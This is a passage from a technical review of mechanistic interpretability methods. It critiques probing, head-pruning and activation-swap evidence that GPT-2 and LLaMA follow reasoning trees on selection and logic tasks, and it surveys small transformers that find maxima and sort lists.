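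Later work has questioned and refined the idea. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and this measure required less tuning of the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74.48 per cent on random tags even though other tests suggested that the probe was learning little. The paper questions the assumption that a network's internal values contain nothing useful for predicting random labels. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to tell whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network.

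The equivalent for GPT-2 would be to label each of the 512 numbers "yes" or "no" at random and see whether the probe could learn the labels from 12 attention weights. It probably could not, since 12 weights are unlikely to be enough to identify individual numbers. But passing this test would not resolve a bigger problem, which is that whether a number is among the k smallest depends heavily on its size, and random labels don't depend on size at all.

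### Low numbers and low ranks

The argument here is the report's own. On random lists, a number's value is a good guide to its rank. If the numbers run from 1 to 500, the k-th smallest of 16 is on average

$$\frac{501\,k}{17}$$

which is 29 for k = 1, 118 for k = 4 and 236 for k = 8. A network trained only for k = 4 could have a head that attends equally to every number below 118, whatever else is on the list. That head would attend to the smallest number in 99 per cent of lists, to the second smallest in 92 per cent, to the third in 76 per cent and to the fourth in 54 per cent. For the fifth and sixth, the figures are 32 and 15 per cent.

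Averaged over many lists, this would look like attention to roughly the four smallest numbers. A network trained for k = 8 could use a cut-off of 236, and its attention would appear to cover roughly the eight smallest. Hou and colleagues present such averages, and the number of items that receive attention in the lower layers grows with k. They expected this growth from the reasoning tree, but fixed cut-offs would also produce it, because each network has its own fixed k.

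To show how high a membership score value alone could produce, the next table compares the published macro F1 with the scores of two hypothetical classifiers. One uses only a number's size and applies the best single cut-off. The other also uses whether the number is the answer, which a probe can detect from the upper layers. Neither uses any information about the rest of the list. The calculation assumes the numbers are evenly spread over their range, with no repeats.

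| k | Value alone | Value, and whether it is the answer | GPT-2's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 100 | 96.4 |
| 2 | 86 | 94 | 96.8 |
| 3 | 88 | 93 | 95.6 |
| 4 | 89 | 93 | 93.9 |
| 5 | 89 | 93 | 93.6 |
| 6 | 90 | 93 | 93.3 |
| 7 | 90 | 93 | 88.1 |
| 8 | 90 | 93 | 89.3 |

For k = 2 and 3, a classifier given GPT-2's attention clearly outperforms one given a number's value and whether it is the answer, by about three points. For k from 4 to 6, the two do about equally well. For k = 7 and 8, the attention classifier does no better than one given the value alone.

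Those three points could come from the model singling out the k smallest numbers, but they could also come from a head that gives smaller numbers larger weights and ignores everything else about the list. If such a head gives a number a weight above 1/3, at most one number on the list can be smaller, because every smaller number has at least as much weight and the weights sum to one. The weight therefore shows that the number is one of the two smallest, even though the head never compares ranks.

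A membership score near 90 per cent is to be expected whether or not GPT-2 performs the first step of the tree. This does not prove that GPT-2 relies on a cut-off. The imaginary classifiers use each exact value, while real attention weights are noisy, so the weights probably contain some information about rank as well.

The root score, by contrast, is well above what the numbers' values alone would give. Among the four smallest numbers, a classifier that judged each number by its value alone could identify the fourth with an F1 of about 58 per cent, while GPT-2's attention gives 93.4 per cent. The upper layers attend to the right answer on most lists, which requires information about the whole list.

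But attention to the answer is attention to the final output, not to an intermediate result. GPT-2 has to output a number from the list, and a natural way to do so is to attend to that number and copy it. A network that found the answer by counting could do the same. The root score would then measure copying, not choosing the largest member of a set.

The layer-by-layer result also fits this account. A head can favour low values in the first layer, but finding the answer takes more layers. At k = 4, value alone would give a membership score of about 79 per cent after rescaling, and knowing the answer would raise it to about 87 per cent, close to the published 88 per cent. A score that starts high and rises slowly is therefore not evidence that the model first formed a set of four numbers.

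### Longer lists

Hou and colleagues found further evidence for two steps when they trained networks on lists of 64 numbers, with k up to 32. As k rose, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to around 15 per cent. The membership score stayed above 30 per cent, but the root score had dropped to zero by the time k reached about 20. They concluded that GPT-2 carries out the two steps in order and that choosing the k-th number fails first.

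A preference for low values would produce the same result. Low numbers are still low when the network gives the wrong answer, so the membership score should stay high. The root score should fall, because a network that is often wrong will often attend to the wrong number at the end. The root score of zero also exaggerates the failure, since GPT-2 still got at least 15 per cent of these lists right. At k = 20 only one in 20 of the candidates is the root, so a vote among eight neighbours will seldom pick the root unless its attention weights are very distinctive.

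### Separating rank from value

Hou and colleagues did not test whether the attention follows rank or value. The *MechanisticProbe* code draws the training and test lists from the same pool of numbers. The researchers tried pools of 256, 384 and 512 numbers to vary the difficulty, but reported only accuracy for these.

A direct test would be to give lists drawn from 251 to 500 to the network trained for k = 4. The fourth smallest number would then average 309, a value that usually ranks about tenth on an ordinary list. A head that attends to numbers below 118 would have none to attend to, while a head that follows rank would still favour the four smallest. On lists drawn from 1 to 250, a cut-off of 118 would instead take in seven or eight numbers rather than four. The network would have to remain accurate on these lists, because otherwise a change in attention might only reflect a general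 failure.

Another test can use the existing lists. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with probes that predict whether an internal state, copied from a run with written reasoning, will lead to a correct direct answer. States from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying where a state came from. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same place and compared its probes' performance on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

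For GPT-2, the shuffle would be restricted to appearances of the same number. Each number in the pool appears about 310 times across the 10,000 test lists. When k = 4, the number 118 would be among the four smallest in roughly half of its appearances. If the probe could distinguish these appearances from the others, the attention weights would have to depend on the other numbers in the list. A head with a fixed preference for low values could still pass this test to some extent, because its weights sum to one and the weight on each number therefore depends on the rest of the list. The shifted lists would be a more decisive test.

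This is a common problem with probes. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that finds grammatical categories in a language model, and warns that this finding may be misleading without controls for correlated features.

### Attention as an explanation

Even if GPT-2's attention followed rank exactly, that would not show how the model uses it. Researchers have debated since 2019 whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that led to identical predictions, and how Serrano and Smith found only a weak link between a word's attention weight and its importance for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits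 of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of this work used classifiers that read a whole text at once. GPT-2 works differently, so the results may not apply to it.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines a task closer to selection. The researchers trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]". A program would use a stack, a list of open brackets with the most recent on top, to determine which closing bracket may come next. The corresponding attention pattern would focus on the last bracket still open, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns. But Wen and colleagues found that two-layer networks with at least 97 per cent accuracy typically did not have them.

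They also proved why this is possible. Once a bracket has been closed, the pair should have no effect on later predictions, so the contributions of its two halves must cancel. If the first layer of a two-layer network supplies only each bracket's type and depth, then under mild conditions the network can predict optimally at any length as long as the second layer's attention satisfies this balance. Many attention patterns do, including uniform attention. Networks closer to balance did better on new data, and training that encouraged balance improved results on longer strings.

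The bracket result is mainly a reason not to expect one particular pattern from an accurate network. The expected pattern did appear in GPT-2, but Wen and colleagues argue that this is not enough either, because readable attention patterns can also mislead. Their theorem does not apply directly to a 12-layer network, but the tally construction illustrates the same point about selection.

There are ways to get more out of attention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input reaches the output. Hou and colleagues decided against accumulating attention in this way, because with a causal mask the first token comes to dominate. If every position gives at least a share ε of its attention to the first token in each layer, that token's share after L layers is at least

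$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^L$$

With ε = 0.1 and 12 layers, this is already 72 per cent. Raw attention has a milder form of the same problem because language models often give the first token far more weight than its content warrants. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists this as one reason for caution.

Wen and colleagues do not object to studies that analyze a whole network, and such studies can find real trees. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) reverse-engineered a small transformer trained to find paths through trees and found an algorithm that climbs one level per layer. GPT-2 could find the k-th smallest number in a similar way, but the attention weights of its last position are not enough to show that it does.

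### LLaMA on logic puzzles and science questions

Hou and colleagues also applied their probe to LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They used two sets of questions that come with reasoning trees. ProofWriter contains logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether a statement is true, given some facts and rules. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, contains multiple-choice questions from school science exams. LLaMA received four solved examples in its prompt, and the team also tested a version trained on the ProofWriter puzzles.

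The trees are shallow. Hou and colleagues limited ProofWriter to puzzles that need at most one rule, which make up about 70 per cent of the data, because longer proofs allow more than one order of reasoning. For example, given that Erin is cold, cold people are rough and rough people are white, a model could first infer that Erin is rough or first combine the two rules into "cold people are white". The researchers could not tell which order LLaMA used, so they left these puzzles out. The selection task has the same ambiguity, since sorting, counting and narrowing all lead to the same number, but they assumed a single tree for that task.

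For LLaMA, the membership score measures whether attention reveals which statements the proof needs, and the root score measures whether it reveals where those statements belong in the tree. The table gives the ProofWriter results for puzzles that need one rule, rounded to the nearest per cent. The trained version of LLaMA answered all of these puzzles correctly.

| Statements in the puzzle | Accuracy with four examples | Membership score, four examples | Membership score, trained | Root score, four examples | Root score, trained |
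|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95 | 45 | 48 | 93 | 96 |
| 8 | 92 | 27 | 40 | 84 | 96 |
| 12 | 91 | 26 | 33 | 78 | 93 |
| 16 | 90 | 17 | 21 | 78 | 89 |
| 20 | 88 | 11 | 16 | 80 | 94 |
| 24 | 86 | 9 | 17 | 80 | 94 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that training makes LLaMA follow the tree more clearly. The table supports this, although the membership score on puzzles that need no rule fell from 57.21 to 49.08 per cent after training. The layer-by-layer results resemble those for GPT-2. With four examples in the prompt, the membership score levelled off by layer 2, and the root score levelled off in the middle layers.

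The trained model's membership scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that it reasons along the tree. On puzzles with 20 statements, LLaMA always answered correctly, but its membership score was only 16 per cent. The raw macro F1 was 55.7 per cent, compared with 47.4 for a classifier that never picks a statement. LLaMA must have used the relevant statements somehow to answer every puzzle correctly. Perhaps a few heads attend to them and the averaging hides it, or the information reaches the last position through other positions. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a probe's failure is only weak evidence that information is absent. But if LLaMA can solve every puzzle with a membership score of 16 per cent, the score misses much of what its answers depend on.

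The mismatch is reversed on ARC, where the membership score was about 97 per cent but LLaMA answered only 56 per cent of the questions correctly. Attention can evidently separate the relevant statements from the rest even when the model answers incorrectly.

The high root scores on ProofWriter may simply reflect differences in wording and position between facts and rules. In a one-step tree, the facts are the leaves and the rule is the root, so the probe only has to tell a fact from a rule. Rules are worded differently from facts, and the *MechanisticProbe* code places all the facts before all the rules. On puzzles with two statements, the attention of a random LLaMA separated them perfectly. The rescaling formula then gives 0/0, yet the paper reports a score of 100 per cent. On longer puzzles the random network was no better than chance, but a trained one could still respond to wording or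 position without doing any reasoning. *Excess Separability* recommends adding a baseline, the best classifier that uses only surface features, which on ProofWriter would separate facts from rules without error.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the scores rise with accuracy by measuring all three on 2,048 random batches of 64 to 128 ProofWriter puzzles. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the root score and 0.27 with the membership score. The first correlation is substantial, but puzzle length may account for part of it. Longer puzzles tend to have lower accuracy and lower root scores, and the code mixes puzzles of different lengths within a batch. A batch with more short puzzles will therefore tend to have higher accuracy and a higher root score, even if the attention pattern has no effect on the answer.

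In a last experiment, they negated one statement that the proof did not need, which should leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10 per cent in batches with a root score below 0.7 and rose by around 4 per cent in those with the highest scores. They took this as evidence that LLaMA is more reliable when it encodes the correct tree. However, the released code negates the first statement of every puzzle, whether or not the proof needs it. This happens because the code compares the text of a statement with a proof that refers to statements only by labels, so it treats every statement as unnecessary. When the proof does need the first statement, negating it may change the correct answer, and the code would count the new answer as a mistake. If the published figures come from this version, some of the drop in accuracy does not reflect robustness. Repeating the experiment with puzzles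 of equal length, and negating only statements the proof does not need, would show how much of the link between root score and robustness remains.

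## Removing attention heads and swapping internal values

A network can hold information that it never uses. Suppose a researcher adds a neuron to GPT-2 that switches on whenever 42 is among the three smallest numbers, but gives it no outgoing connections. A probe could read the neuron perfectly, but the network's answers would not change. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a neuron, which records grammatical gender, and points out that trained networks often contain similar signals that nobody added.

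To learn whether GPT-2 uses the information a probe can read from it, a researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes. Hou and colleagues removed attention heads and found that GPT-2 depends on heads that respond to the size of numbers. But almost any method of finding the k-th smallest number would depend on such heads, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-2 follows the reasoning tree.

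### Pruning heads by what they focus on

Hou and colleagues sorted GPT-2's 144 heads by what they attend to. For each head, they averaged the attention of the last position over the test lists in two ways, once by the rank of the numbers and once by their place in the list. They then measured how concentrated each average was, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the average share of attention that goes to rank i or place i. An entropy of 0 means all the attention goes to one rank or place. The maximum for a list of four numbers is 2 bits, which means attention is spread evenly. Some imaginary heads on random lists of four show how the two measures differ.

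| Head | Entropy by size | Entropy by place |
|---|---|---|
| Always attends to the smallest number | 0 | 2 |
| Splits its attention between the two smallest | 1 | 2 |
| Always attends to the first number in the list | 2 | 0 |
| Attends equally to all four | 2 | 2 |

Because the lists are in random order, no head can score low on both measures. Hou and colleagues found that most heads in the trained network scored low on one of them, so they could label these heads as size heads or position heads.

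They then removed heads in order, lowest entropy first. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the top 10 per cent of size heads, about 14 heads, but changed little when they removed 40 per cent of the heads in order of position entropy, about 58 heads. For k = 1, the network stayed accurate even after losing 90 per cent of its heads in that order. The remaining 14 or so heads are plenty for finding a minimum, since one head can do it in theory.

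### What the pruning result can support

Hou and colleagues argue that removing size heads should change the probing scores and removing position heads should not, because the reasoning tree depends on the size of the numbers and not on their place in the list. Since removing size heads also lowers accuracy, they infer a causal relationship between the probing scores and performance, and conclude that GPT-2 reasons along the tree.

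The inference fails because accuracy and the probing scores both depend on the heads. Removing a head can therefore disrupt the attention pattern and make the answer wrong, even if the pattern doesn't show how the network found the answer. Hou and colleagues also inferred the change in probing scores instead of measuring it after each removal.

A bigger problem is that the alternatives to the tree predict the same result. Sorting, repeated removal, narrowing and counting all compare sizes, and none of them depends on where a number stands in the list. A network that used any of these methods could lose many position heads without harm, but would probably perform worse without its size heads. So would a network with heads that simply favor low numbers. On 16 evenly spaced numbers, a head that gives smaller numbers more attention can have a size entropy of about 2.8 bits, compared with 3 bits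 for a head that picks out exactly the eight smallest. The ranking would treat both as size heads and remove the cruder one first.

The order of removal also makes it hard to tell which step of the tree the damage affects. For k = 3, a head that always attends to the answer has a size entropy of 0, while a head that splits its attention evenly among the three smallest numbers has 1.58 bits. Hou and colleagues removed the heads with the lowest size entropy first, so the first 14 removed may have been mostly heads that copy the finished answer to the output. If so, accuracy would collapse regardless of how the network had found the answer.

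The experiment counts against two theoretically possible methods. One is a tally with no later attention step. Its heads attend evenly to the whole list, which puts them last in the order of size entropy, so removing the first 10 per cent of heads in that order should not have hurt performance. The other is block-by-block merging, in which the last position collects the smallest numbers of each block from fixed places in the list. The heads that do this would have very low position entropy, so the network should have failed soon after Hou and colleagues began removing position heads. Neither result is conclusive, because a network can have spare heads for the same job, but both are more informative than the general contrast between size and position.

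### Heads with the expected pattern and no expected effect

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how often a head's attention pattern predicts its importance. The study used three language models that run about one billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each had four tasks:

- Names: complete "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to" with "Mary".
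- Greater-than: complete "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43.
- Successor: continue a series such as days of the week.
- Binding: recall which of two people lives in which city.

For each task, Xu picked heads with the attention pattern the task seems to require. On the greater-than task, for example, these were the five heads that attended most selectively from the last position to the final two digits of the starting year. Xu then replaced each chosen head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes what the head contributes about a particular prompt. As a control, Xu did the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers, each the same size as the chosen set.

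The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Heads removed | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than heads | −69 (0.0) | −1 (0.0) | −5 (0.0) |
| Heads that attend to the correct name | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Successor heads | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |

The greater-than task is the closest to selection, because it also requires comparing numbers. All three models got 99.6 per cent of the prompts right and had heads with the expected pattern. Pythia could hardly do the task after these heads were removed, but OLMo's accuracy barely changed. Before the removal, OLMo's scores for years above the starting year were on average 5.0 higher than its scores for years below it, and removing the heads reduced this margin by about 2. The right answer still scored highest, so accuracy alone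 would not have shown the effect.

On the names task, Pythia did slightly better without the heads that attend to the correct name. Removing heads that attend to the preceding token hurt performance most, lowering it by 82 points. According to Xu, these earlier heads had already computed the answer, and the later ones only copied it. GPT-2's late attention to the answer might have a similar explanation, although some of its size heads clearly matter.

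Even a large drop can be misleading, because removing other heads from the same layers may also cause one. OLMo lost 81 points on the successor task without the chosen heads, but it lost an average of 57.5 without random heads from the same layers. All five chosen heads were in the first layer, where the model does its basic processing of the input, and removing any five heads there is destructive. Hou and colleagues don't report a test with random heads from the same layers. They did remove equal numbers of size heads and position heads, which is a partial substitute, but the two kinds may be concentrated in different layers. If many of the first 14 size heads are in GPT-2's first layer, removing 14 others from that layer might do nearly as much damage.

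Removing heads only in groups can also hide opposite effects. On the binding task, Pythia's accuracy rose from 49.0 to 86.4 per cent when Xu removed the five heads with the expected pattern, and removing any one of them alone also raised it. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text, and their output seems to have interfered with the task. In OLMo, a similar group contained three heads that improved performance, one that reduced it and one that had no effect.

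Redundancy causes the reverse problem. Removing one group of heads in Pythia improved its performance on the names task, and removing another lowered it by 33 points. Removing both lowered it by 53 points and made the model rank the wrong name above the right one. Heads that seem useless when removed alone can evidently back up others.

These findings carry over to GPT-2 only to a limited extent. Xu studied one trained copy of each model and found only one clear case of interference. Those models also learned the tasks as a by-product of learning to predict text, whereas Hou and colleagues trained each GPT-2 on a single task, which may have left fewer heads that have a suggestive attention pattern but do nothing. Still, the attention patterns of the GPT-2 heads cannot replace tests of each head's effect.

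### A swap experiment for k = 3

To find out what information a head carried, a researcher needs an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's state from a run on one list, the source, into a run on another, the base. If h is the vector at the last position after some layer, the replacement is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The matrix P picks out the directions in h that are supposed to hold the intermediate result and leaves everything else alone.

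Hou and colleagues did not try this on GPT-2. A test of their claim for k = 3 would change one member of the set of the three smallest numbers. If the source is 42, 7, 9, 18, 63, narrowing predicts an output of 18 after the swap. But 18 is also the correct answer for the source, so a network that had simply received that answer would pass too.

Three other sources avoid this problem. The base is 42, 7, 95, 18, 63 each time, and the researcher copies only the part of the state that concerns a single number.

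| | Swap A | Swap B | Swap C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source list | 42, 7, 9, 11, 63 | 80, 7, 95, 90, 63 | 42, 7, 95, 50, 63 |
| Number whose record is copied | 42, fourth smallest | 63, second smallest | 42, second smallest |
| **Predicted output** | | | |
| Narrow to the three smallest, take the largest | 18 | 63 | 42 |
| Remove the minimum twice, take the minimum | 42 | 42 | 63 |
| Count, take the number with count 3 | none | 42 | none |
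| Copied part contains the source's answer | 11 | 80 | 50 |
| Copied part has no effect | 42 | 42 | 42 |

In swap B, for example, 63 is one of the three smallest numbers in the source. A network that narrows the list would add 63 to 7, 18 and 42, then take the largest of the four, 63. A network that counts would give 63 a count of 2, but 42 would still have a count of 3 and remain the answer. A network that repeatedly removes the smallest number would discard 63 along with 7 and 18, leaving 42 as the smallest remaining number. A network that sorts would behave like one that counts if it stores a place for each number.

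Only narrowing predicts outputs of 18, 63 and 42 across the three swaps. The entries marked "none" are less useful because GPT-2 always outputs something, and a network that counts imprecisely might output 18 in swap A. However, imprecise counting gives no reason to expect 63 in swap B.

These swaps would also distinguish a number's rank from its value, which the probing scores could not do. A head that attends to every number below a fixed cut-off treats 42 the same way in all of these lists, so copying its representation of 42 from one list to another would change almost nothing.

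*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* lists three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent it. The wrong answers are informative because they can provide evidence of misrepresentation. After swap B, the network's record would wrongly include 63 among the smallest numbers, and that error should cause the network to output 63.

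A real experiment would use lists of 16 numbers and many thousands of pairs. It would target the last position and repeat the swaps after each layer. The root score does not become high until layer 10, so if Hou and colleagues are right, the swaps should work at some earlier layer. If they work only in the last few layers, that would suggest the copied part belongs to the final answer.

Finding the right directions is the hard part. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, distributed alignment search. The researcher chooses an algorithm and how many directions to use, then uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the network's internal space under which the swaps have the predicted effects. The researcher then tests the rotation on new pairs of inputs. Because the rotation is optimized to make the swaps succeed, a high score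 is weaker evidence than it would be if the researcher had chosen the directions in advance.

### Whether a swap can identify one algorithm

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* measured how bad this problem can get in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The study tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect score on every swap. Both algorithms had perfect matches. The study also found 85 parts of the network that could do the task alone, each with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700.

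XOR is unusually easy to match, however, because apart from noise it has only four possible inputs, which leaves few swaps on which a wrong algorithm could fail. Lists of 16 numbers allow far more swaps, and the table above shows that a few well-chosen ones can separate the main candidates. Training a network on several functions at once also reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. But a larger network does not by itself solve the problem, since the study found 3,209 working subnetworks in the last layers of one that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

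If two procedures passed every test, the dispute over which one GPT-2 follows would remain open. One reply is that several explanations can be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change an output, but it doesn't resolve the dispute.

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits curved, arbitrarily complicated transformations. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if these are allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal states. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then identify each input from its state and rearrange the states to fit any algorithm the researcher chooses. In that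 case the transformation is carrying out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm for the names task to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. But the match broke down when they tested it on names not used in the search. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. These results favour simple transformations and tests on unfamiliar inputs, although their paper finds no principled way to decide how simple a transformation must be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which transformations are allowed. It gives the example of a network that compares two pairs of objects, where a rotation was enough to reveal the expected intermediate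 steps.

A search restricted to linear transformations can still mislead. *Parasite Features* shows how a swap can combine two unrelated directions, one that only separates the inputs and one that affects the output. For example, a network state might have two coordinates. The first is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" and has no effect on the verb. The second is −1 for a singular verb and would produce a plural verb if it rose above 0. "Man" is then (−1, −1) and "woman" is (+1, −1). A swap along the diagonal between the two coordinates moves "man" to (0, 0), which is the threshold for a plural verb. A rotation can't move it past the threshold in this example, but a linear transformation that also stretches the space can. The swap would then make it look as if the network used gender to choose between singular and plural.

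Sutter and colleagues produced this illusion in Pythia 1B, and found what looks like another in the arithmetic of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one from 7 + 4. Replacing the model's internal value for the carry with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well when the researchers used a transformation only slightly more flexible than a rotation. But when they deleted the two directions involved, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on those directions, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

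An earlier dispute concerned a similar illusion. Makelov and colleagues objected to swaps that exploit directions the network normally ignores, and Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions. Their exchange makes it hard to dismiss a result on geometry alone, so the deletion test is a useful addition.

The GPT-2 experiment would have the same risk. The network must have some direction that raises the score for 63, since it outputs 63 on many lists. A search could connect this direction to any signal that 63 is a low number, and swap B would then succeed even if GPT-2 never narrowed the list. Swap A is less likely to succeed this way, because the predicted answer is the second smallest number, which changes with the rest of the list. Raising the score for one fixed number could not produce these changing answers, although lowering the score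 for 42 might sometimes leave 18 with the highest score.

A convincing version of the experiment would therefore allow only rotations, test them on lists whose other numbers were not used in the search, and run the same search on an untrained GPT-2. It would also delete the directions it found and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting random directions in the same layer. If the swaps still gave 18, 63 and 42, counting and repeated removal would be poor explanations of the network. An unlisted procedure might fit equally well, but it would have to use something very like the set of the three smallest numbers.

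## How small trained networks find a maximum, sort a list or pick the second-largest number

A swap experiment tests a guess about the algorithm, but in a network with a few thousand weights or fewer, researchers can sometimes work the algorithm out from the weights. GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, far too many for this, but small networks show which methods training tends to produce. On two tasks close to selection, the methods are simple. The network finds a maximum with a single attention step, and it sorts a list by repeating a similar step for each number it writes. A network that picks the second-largest number does build up intermediate results, but its design forces it to.

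### Finding the maximum with one head

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had about 8,300 weights in one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP, and each started from different random weights. On average, they got 99.92 per cent of all possible lists right.

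An attention head's query-key circuit sets how much attention each number receives, and its output-value circuit sets what an attended number adds to the scores of the possible answers. In these networks, a number's attention score rises by an average of 1.236 for each unit of size, so a number gets about 3.4 (e^1.236) times the attention weight of a number one unit smaller. Its position in the list makes almost no difference. The output-value circuit then copies the attended number, so attending to 41 mainly raises the score for the answer 41.

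On the list 12, 40, 41, 7, the head gives 41 about 77 per cent of its attention and 40 about 23 per cent. It copies both numbers in those proportions, so the network outputs 41. The method works even on 40, 40, 40, 41, because 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as each 40, which is 53 per cent of the total. It is weakest on very small numbers, since copying is unreliable up to about 6, but only about one list in 7,000 has all four numbers in that range.

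The attention scores for 0 and 63 differ by about 78, much more than the spread of 5.7 that Veličković and colleagues measured in language models. If scores rise this steeply from one number to the next and no numbers repeat, the maximum would receive at least 71 per cent of the attention on a list of any length.

This algorithm has no intermediate step. The head never compares two numbers, and no later layer uses its output. Yet its attention puts the numbers in the right order. On the list 60, 59, 57, 20, the attention weights are about 76, 22, 2 and 0 per cent. A researcher probing the attention could pick out the two or three largest numbers, although the network never forms such a set. GPT-2's attention to the k smallest numbers could mislead in the same way. In the small network, the trained weights confirm that the attention pattern comes from size alone.

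The mirror image of this head would return the smallest number, so it would solve the selection task only for k = 1.

The format of the input numbers may also matter. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series of small networks for others to decode, includes a one-layer transformer that finds the maximum of single-digit numbers and a two-layer one for two-digit numbers split into digits. With split digits, a network has to combine tens and units before it can compare whole numbers, so a second layer would be useful. Hou and colleagues avoided this by using only numbers that GPT-2 encodes as one token.

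### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Gross and colleagues then measured how much of the 99.92 per cent accuracy follows from their explanation by proving lower bounds on accuracy. Each proof calculates a number from the network's weights and includes a general argument that, for any network of the same design, the number calculated this way never exceeds that network's true accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof has to assume the worst case. A good explanation should therefore give a high bound with little calculation.

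The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists and counts the correct answers, which requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the fact that the attention head outputs a weighted average. To show that the network is right on 5, 9, 41, 20, it is enough to check the lists that end in 20, have 41 as their maximum and contain either 5 or 9 but not both, because a mix of 5 and 9 cannot cause a larger error than the worse of the two does alone. This reduces the problem to combinations of three numbers. The shortest proofs check only pairs. For these, the researchers needed the full explanation of how the network works, including the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the list.

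| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, best version | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, attention simplified to depend mainly on size | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Check pairs, crude bound on the path that bypasses the head | 2 million | 0.0003% |

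Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies on each network: the first two proofs and 100 variants of the pair method. Shorter proofs generally gave lower bounds, but among proofs of the same length, bounds were higher for networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone. The bound can therefore serve as a rough grade for an explanation, which attention maps and probing scores don't provide.

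The explanation can still be right even though the bound is only 70 per cent. The size-based part of the attention calculation is about 620 times as strong as the next largest part. The many small remaining parts look like noise and mostly cancel out, but a proof has to justify that, and nobody has found a short justification. In the last row of the table, a careless worst-case bound on the path that bypasses the head makes the proof worthless, even though that path contributes almost nothing to real answers. Simplifying each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately caused a similar problem, because the possible errors multiplied.

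These difficulties arose in a network with one layer and no MLPs, so a comparable proof for a 12-layer GPT-2 is a long way off. But the approach reveals a gap in the evidence of Hou and colleagues, who describe two steps without saying how much of GPT-2's accuracy those steps would produce on their own.

Estimating a network's accuracy is less demanding than guaranteeing it. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, aimed to use the weights of a network trained to find the maximum to estimate the average probability it gives to the right answer. An estimate can treat small leftover terms as random, while a proof has to assume the worst case for them.

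### Sorting one number at a time

In 2023 Callum McDougall designed a small sorting transformer and worked out how it operates. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained many versions of it to study how its parts develop. The standard version has one layer, two attention heads and no MLP. It receives ten different numbers from 0 to 50, a separator and the sorted list so far, and it outputs the next number.

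The query-key circuit directs attention from the last token to the smallest number in the list that is larger than that token. It does this by giving each pair of numbers a fixed score. When the last token is 18, the score is highest for numbers just above 18, falls for larger ones and is low for 18 and everything below it. The output-value circuit copies the number that receives attention. Here is an idealised run on the shorter list 42, 7, 31, 18.

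| Last token | Larger numbers on the list | Number with the most attention | Output |
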